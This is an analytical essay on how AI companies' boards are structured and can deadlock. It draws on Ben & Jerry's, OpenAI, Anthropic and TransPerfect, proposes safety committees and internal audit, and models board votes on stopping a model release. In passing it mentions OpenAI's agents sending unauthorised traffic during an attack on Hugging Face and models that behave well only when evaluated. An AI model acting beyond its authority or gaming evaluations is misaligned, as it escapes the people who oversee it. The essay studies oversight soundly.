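The arrangement broke down over a licence. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law reportedly barred the licensee from selling in only some of the places under Israel's control, so ending sales in the territory probably meant ending them in Israel too.

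The documents could be read either way on whether the decision belonged to the board. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not fit the company's historical mission, which centred on matters such as sustainability and farming, and that the articles required the mission to be "nonpartisan". But the same sentence of the articles commits the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the merger agreement allowed its objectives to evolve. Unilever could equally describe the choice of a licensee as a business decision, so a vote of nine to two could not settle which side had the final say.

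Unilever settled the dispute by bypassing the board. In June 2022 it ended a lawsuit brought by the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territory for as long as he wished. The board sued Unilever a week later. Under a settlement that December and an amendment the following year, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers.

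The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the charities that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, picked for 2023, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and silenced the company on Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees had resisted an audit.

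Later that year Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. That left only the owner's two appointees on a board with eleven seats. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. The former directors have asked the court to let them challenge the changes, and the lawsuit was still open when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026.

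### Whether directors free of investors do too much

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians are hard to reward. A company can pay a director for raising profits, but "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to measure, so guardians have no incentive that keeps them on course. Investors can't dismiss them either. Guardians may do too little or too much, and in the worst case they cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also setting back their own mission.

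They see double trouble at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted the ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. OpenAI directors who distrusted Altman on safety almost destroyed the company, and then most of them lost their seats while he kept his job. Several prominent safety-minded researchers later left. In their view, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to change this, because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and the Group's charter requires directors to ignore investors' interests on safety questions. The charter also shields directors from liability for doing so.

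Anthropic, by contrast, gave investors what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch": a large enough majority can end the company's trust. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says the trust's guardians will probably back off if investors strongly object, "because they don't want to be thrown out". Fried and Reiter accept that weaker guardians are more likely to do too little.

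The case against guardians is weaker than the label suggests, because it rests on two companies and the harm at one of them is hard to trace to the board. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the article they cite blamed rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive left during the battle, but the Reuters headline they cite links his exit to a "debacle" over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

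The harm to each mission is uncertain too. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to end the sales, but they won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers that Unilever was unlikely to have made otherwise. At OpenAI, Altman was already trying to remove Helen Toner, one of the directors who opposed him, so those directors might have lost control of the board even if they had done nothing. The paper counts Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left because of Altman's dismissal, but she had led the effort to bring him back.

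TransPerfect is a problem for the paper's explanation. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under normal directors, who answer to people with money at stake. But TransPerfect's directors were themselves the investors. Each owned roughly half of a profitable company, and their fight still damaged it for years, so accountability to investors does not help when the investors are fighting each other.

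A kill switch would have done little for Ben & Jerry's either. Unilever owned the whole company, so it alone would have decided any shareholder vote to remove the guardians, leaving the board with no independence. A kill switch makes sense only where many shareholders have to agree. At OpenAI in 2023, one might have restored Altman in a more orderly way, but staff and Microsoft restored him in five days without it. Since Anthropic's listing, the power to override its trust seems to have moved from investors to founders and employees, so that power may no longer protect the people Fried had in mind.

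### Whether they do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts the opposite. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a buyer offers to take over a company and raise its profits by, for example, polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares won't decide whether the takeover succeeds, so they sell even if they dislike pollution. Managers expect this and pollute more before anyone makes a bid.

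The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they tried to prevent drift by weakening ordinary shareholders. Both companies paid scarce researchers partly in shares and took money from the technology companies that supplied their computing power. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. A share sale in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals that would have let staff sell their shares, and some considered marking the company's value down to zero. Altman had once said that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed without Microsoft's servers.

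The chapter describes its own account of OpenAI as speculation, and money was only one of the reasons staff wanted Altman back. Still, its main point fits the events better than an explanation based on the board's size. Four directors had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't control whether 700 people came to work.

The directors of Ben & Jerry's sued their owner twice and resigned rather than sign its code. But the owner still won most of the practical disputes, because it controlled the chief executive, the website and the money. In its first lawsuit the board complained that Unilever had stopped paying the directors. This supports the chapter's view that power lies with whoever controls the resources a company needs, though here that was an ordinary shareholder. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the governance structure for exposing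 the mission to "an unchecked parent corporation". On that reading, the independent directors had too little power, and Fried and Reiter's remedy would make things worse.

TransPerfect had no mission to drift from, but its case shows that staff pressure works only under certain conditions. Mass resignations and pleas from senior managers did not end the founders' feud, because the staff had no single demand, no rival offering to hire them all together, and no way to make either founder sell. The resignations mattered mainly as evidence in court.

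Fried and Reiter study the decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter studies why it did not last the week. A board can overreach and then collapse, and overreaching may make collapse more likely, because directors who replace the losers of a public fight remember it. The papers differ more about what a future OpenAI board would do. Fried and Reiter's analysis implies that it may again put the company at risk, while the chapter's implies that it will avoid confrontation. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen its restructuring terms to help a stock market listing.

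The chapter also raises a doubt about Anthropic's trust that Fried and Reiter's kill switch does not address. Shareholders who can sue to enforce the trust are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing a profitable but unsafe product, though they might sue trustees who cost them money.

The chapter's remedies would change how staff are paid instead of how votes are held. Staff could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest after three years would not make a researcher care about a danger that appears in ten. A company could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash. According to the chapter, too few lenders would probably want them.

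### Where the comparison fails

TransPerfect could survive four years of litigation because clients still needed translations and the business covered its own costs. An AI developer that depends on new funding and on a few hundred researchers with other offers might not last a month, so a court could act too late to help. Selling the company to the higher bidder would also be a poor remedy for an AI developer, because the sale would decide who controlled its models, whereas at TransPerfect it decided which founder became richer. If a charity owned the business, the proceeds could not simply go to the quarrelling directors.

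Ben & Jerry's is a poor guide to how much power guardians have. Its directors never controlled the company's staff or budget, so Unilever could defeat them by signing a contract. OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of the business, which makes it harder to work around. The restructuring terms also address the problem Ben & Jerry's had in separating the board's decisions from commercial ones. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so a manager would have a weak case for calling a delayed release a commercial matter.

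The stakes differ most of all. An ice-cream company loses sales and goodwill from a mistaken boycott, so it is reasonable to judge its directors largely by what investors lost. A mistaken release of an AI model could hurt people who own no shares, and stopping it might be worth a large loss to investors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. They doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because rivals without guardians would take the business that the cautious companies turned down.

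## Proposals for size, independence and expertise

A company can reduce the risk of deadlock by changing how many directors it has, how they vote or who fills their seats. It needs separate rules to get directors who are independent of the chief executive and who can judge whether an AI model is safe, and few people meet both requirements.

### Devices against deadlock

An odd number of seats prevents ties only while every director attends and votes. People who set up oversight bodies for AI have not always chosen an odd number. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the sizes of five ethics boards, and three are even: Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members, Microsoft's internal ethics committee had 20 and Google's short-lived advisory council had 8.

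A casting vote, such as the one Anthropic gave its chief executive, settles ties without adding a director. But it lets half the board pass any ordinary motion if the holder is among them, as three directors could on a board of six. An outside chair would be a more neutral holder, though ties could still go unresolved if the chair is absent or has a conflict of interest. Schuett and colleagues also mention quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel. This would probably make ties rarer, but a minority could outvote a majority that cared less.

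Start-ups often have a neutral director who breaks ties. On a divided board, that director decides every disputed question, so each side has a reason to court them. The judge in the TransPerfect case feared that such an appointment could last for decades, but a tie-breaker could instead serve only until one dispute ends. Schuett and colleagues list a similar option for ethics boards, which could give outside experts a vote on a single issue. Such an expert could advise a Delaware board but could vote only after becoming a director.

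A deadline for filling vacancies might have helped OpenAI in 2023. Its Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano about seven weeks before a deadline that two attorneys general had set. A deadline in a company's own bylaws is weaker, because directors who tie over a candidate can still be tied when it expires. A bylaw deadline therefore needs a consequence, such as passing the choice to someone else.

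That could be an outside body such as Anthropic's trust, although the trust was slow to fill one of its board seats and could deadlock too. Christopher Stubbs joined the trust in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. If the three earlier trustees all stayed, the trust now has four members and can split two to two.

A company can prepare for recusals by choosing in advance who will replace a director with a conflict of interest. Delaware law lets a board name some of its directors as alternates for absent or disqualified members of a committee. The law has no equivalent for the full board, so a company that wants alternates has to send the decision to a committee. A committee of three could keep three votes on a supply contract even if one member owned shares in the supplier. The choice of alternate may decide the result, so the order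 of replacement should be fixed before any dispute begins. Alternates don't help if a director denies having a conflict.

A supermajority rule makes inaction more likely, so it is useful only for decisions where inaction is safer. OpenAI reportedly has such a rule for dismissing its chief executive. On a board of nine, any four directors could block a model's release if releasing it required a two-thirds vote, but any four could also let the release go ahead if stopping it required one. Schuett and colleagues warn that a threshold set too high could "bias the board towards inaction". They favour requiring both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, to remove members of an ethics board, so that nobody loses a seat over an unpopular decision.

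### What advice about ethics boards offers directors

The ethics board that Schuett and colleagues describe is separate from the board of directors. It might advise the directors, review model releases or protect whistleblowers. They report that most such boards have 10 to 20 members and recommend adding members as the workload grows. A larger board can examine more cases in more detail and include a wider range of people. A smaller board can discuss and agree more easily, but a single conflict of interest matters more.

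These trade-offs also apply to directors, although the argument from workload is weaker because directors can hand detailed work to staff, while an ethics board may have to review each model itself. Directors must still be able to meet quickly. Schuett and colleagues note that a board that can hold extra meetings only when the company asks for them cannot respond properly to an emergency. Google's council planned four meetings a year, and the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, held two official ones.

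The advice on appointments applies less well to boards that control a company. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. This arrangement is meant to keep the company from influencing the board, and it makes sense for a group of advisers. But when the board controls the company, as OpenAI's nonprofit board does, letting members choose their successors also removes an important check on the board.

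Axon's ethics board could only advise the company. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The board had an odd number of members and a large majority on one side, but no power to stop the plan. Of the ethics boards Schuett and colleagues discuss, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those covered what people post on Facebook and Instagram.

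One proposal would give an ethics board more weight by contract. A company's directors could override the ethics board's decision only with a majority at least as large as the one behind it. For example, if eight of ten ethics board members opposed a release, six of seven directors would have to vote for it. Few companies would agree to this, because it takes power away from them.

### Safety committees made up of directors

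Fan and Nguyen propose that state law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, modelled on the audit committee, with three independent directors who are all AI safety experts. The committee would follow new risks, oversee safety audits and recommend a compliance programme to the full board. They accept that this would cost young companies money, but think the danger justifies it.

A committee of three cannot tie if everyone votes, but if one member is recused, the other two must agree to reach a decision. The proposal also bears on the size of the whole board, since three safety experts would fill half the seats on a board of six and a third on a board of nine. Because the committee only makes recommendations, the three experts would need two more votes to win on a board of nine.

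Six AI developers and suppliers have since made a looser commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in an outside auditor. An independent board committee should oversee the internal and external reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

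Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the agreement carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced some dates in December. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

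The effect will vary between companies. OpenAI's Foundation already has a committee that can halt a model's release, a stronger power than reading audit reports. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned no safety committee when it went public, so it would have to create one or give the work to another committee. Elon Musk could remove any member who caused trouble. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the commitments go little further than what the companies were already doing, but notes that the text leaves room for making them law. If that happens, the legal meaning of "independent" will matter a great deal.

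### How independent is independent enough?

Stock exchanges mostly judge independence by a director's ties to the company. Nasdaq rules out anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years. It also rules out executives of any business whose payments to or from the company in any of those years exceeded 5 percent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director. The board must also decide that the director has no other relationship that would interfere with their judgement.

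The 5 percent limit is loose for a large AI developer. If the developer has revenue of $20 billion, the chief executive of a customer that spends $1 billion a year on its models could still pass the test. Stricter tests would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, as Anthropic did when it chose its first trustees, or anyone who works for a supplier or customer. The table applies the different tests to four imaginary candidates.

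| Candidate | Nasdaq's specific limits | No shares | No supplier or customer ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capitalist who owns shares | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Head of a bank that provides 1 percent of revenue | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Researcher who left five years ago and kept shares | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Professor with no shares or contracts | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of these tests covers who can remove a director, so SpaceX directors who need Musk's votes to stay on the board can still count as independent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can stop a dangerous AI project, takes a broader test from NASA, where people who check safety-critical software have separate technical staff, managers and budgets. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire a supervisor inside an AI company and who pays the supervisor's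 pension.

A director barred from holding shares by a strict financial test loses little if excessive caution ruins the company, which is part of Fried and Reiter's objection to mission guardians. Companies also have to pay for serious work. Axon gave ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums. A fixed fee gives a director no stake in the share price, but a director who relies on it still has a reason to avoid losing the seat.

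Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside evaluators, so that no company pays the people who check its work. The same fund could pay safety directors. But directors owe duties to their own company, and its investors might object if rivals helped to pay those directors.

### People who are both expert and independent

Schuett and colleagues expect most ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Fan and Nguyen specify expertise in AI safety, and they note that audit committees already include a financial expert. An AI company's directors could use all of these kinds of expertise. Technical knowledge helps them understand test results, and safety knowledge helps them notice which tests are missing. Lawyers can explain the board's powers, and financial experts can work out how long a delay the company could afford.

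The study of bank directors before the financial crisis showed that expertise does not guarantee caution. An independent director, meanwhile, may lack the knowledge to challenge an engineer. A retired judge with no ties to the industry could pass every test in the table and still not know what to ask about a model that behaves well only when it is being evaluated.

People who are both independent and expert are hard to find. If each of the accord's six signatories had the committee that Fan and Nguyen propose, they would need 18 independent safety experts between them. Schuett and colleagues call the relevant expertise scarce and expect few qualified people to accept full-time board work. But part-time members may not have time to examine a company's risk management properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people able to supervise an AI company have often worked for one, or will later.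 They suggest a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company.

Christiano has been both an OpenAI researcher and an Anthropic trustee, which shows how small the field is. A ban on former employees would have excluded him from the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Nasdaq's three-year limit would not have. He has criticised the company despite having worked there, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

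Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of willing board candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, an investors' trade group. This would make experts easier to find but would not add to their number, and investors are an odd choice to host a list of people who may need to resist them.

A company can also seek independence and expertise in different people. It could require an independent majority and, separately, a minimum number of safety specialists, some of whom might have past ties to the industry. Specialists with current conflicts of interest could advise without voting. The independent directors would then have to recognise good advice, which is easier if it comes from more than one person.

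### What directors are able to find out

Even expert directors usually work part-time and depend on managers for information. Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner both complained of this after leaving OpenAI's board, and Toner wants structures that involve more people.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that would give directors a second source of information. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior managers and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett uses the common "three lines" model, in which the first line builds the product and manages its risks, the second helps and challenges the first, and the internal auditors, as the third, check the other two. Staff could also bring concerns to the auditors if they feared punishment from their managers.

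Internal auditors who reported to directors might have helped in the case of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel, say that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic from its AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Auditors might have raised the alarm sooner, but they might also have missed the significance of the traffic, as the engineers did. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot weak practices. Studies in other industries link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but he found no research on its use at leading AI developers.

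Better information would prevent only some ties. Two directors who disagree because one has not seen a test result may agree once both have read it. But if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, an accurate report may only make the disagreement clearer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone to have the power to act on what the checkers find. A named person would be responsible for each important decision. An independent supervisor inside the company, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop certain steps, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body. Each stage would have a time limit, so a divided board could delay a warning but not hold it back indefinitely.

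They compare this with a rocket launch, where the team responsible for each system reports and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. The comparison works poorly for ordinary directors. If each of nine directors had a veto and judged correctly 70 percent of the time, as in the earlier voting model, the board would approve only 4 percent of safe releases. At 99 percent accuracy, it would approve 91 percent. A veto is better suited to a specialist who checks one thing against limits agreed beforehand.

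Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays at OpenAI partly meets that standard, but he did not identify the models. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted their ideas.

### Three boards compared

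Suppose that boards of six, seven and nine each have two directors in a safety bloc and two in an executive bloc. That leaves two undecided directors on the board of six, three on the board of seven and five on the board of nine. The safety bloc wants to stop a model's release, and the executive bloc wants the board to approve it. The undecided directors split as evenly as possible, with any extra vote going to the safety bloc.

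The next table shows the result of each motion. A vacancy in the safety bloc has the same effect here as the recusal of an undecided director who would have voted to stop the release, if that director leaves the room.

| Situation | Motion | Six directors | Seven directors | Nine directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | Stop | Fails, 3–3 | Passes, 4–3 | Passes, 5–4 |
| Everyone votes | Approve | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–4 | Fails, 4–5 |
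| One vacancy or recusal | Stop | Fails, 2–3 | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 4–4 |
| One vacancy or recusal | Approve | Passes, 3–2 | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 4–4 |
| Two-thirds rule | Stop | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 4–3 | Fails, 5–4 |
| Two-thirds rule | Approve | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–4 | Fails, 4–5 |

With one safety vote missing, the board of six approves the release, while the two larger boards tie. A tie blocks the release if managers need the board's approval, but allows it if managers can release the model unless the board objects. A casting vote would break the tie, and if the chief executive held it, the board would approve the release.

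The result depends on which director is recused. If it had been an undecided director who opposed stopping the release, the motion to stop it would have passed on all three boards under a simple majority.

Undecided directors would not always split evenly. The next table shows how many of their votes a motion needs and its chance of passing if each undecided director is equally likely to vote for or against it. Rows that name no motion apply to both motions.

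| Situation | Six directors | Seven directors | Nine directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 2 of 2 (25%) | 2 of 3 (50%) | 3 of 5 (50%) |
| Safety seat vacant, motion to stop | 2 of 2 (25%) | 3 of 3 (13%) | 4 of 5 (19%) |
| Safety seat vacant, motion to approve | 1 of 2 (75%) | 2 of 3 (50%) | 3 of 5 (50%) |
| Undecided director recused | 1 of 1 (50%) | 2 of 2 (25%) | 3 of 4 (31%) |
| Two-thirds rule | 2 of 2 (25%) | 3 of 3 (13%) | 4 of 5 (19%) |
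| All three at once, motion to stop | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | 4 of 4 (6%) |
| All three at once, motion to approve | 1 of 1 (50%) | 2 of 2 (25%) | 3 of 4 (31%) |

The two-thirds rule makes no difference on the board of six, where a simple majority is already four votes. On the board of seven, it cuts the chance of passing either motion from 50 percent to 13 percent. A recusal makes the board of six more likely to act because it leaves five voters. But if the recused director stays in the room and counts as present, neither bloc can reach four votes and both motions fail.

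The board of nine copes best with absences, but only because it has more undecided directors. If a company instead gave each bloc a third member and kept three undecided directors, its board of nine would have the same chances as the board of seven in every row. The advantage of nine seats therefore depends on finding five people whom neither bloc can count on, and at least some of them would need to understand the technology well enough to judge the release themselves.
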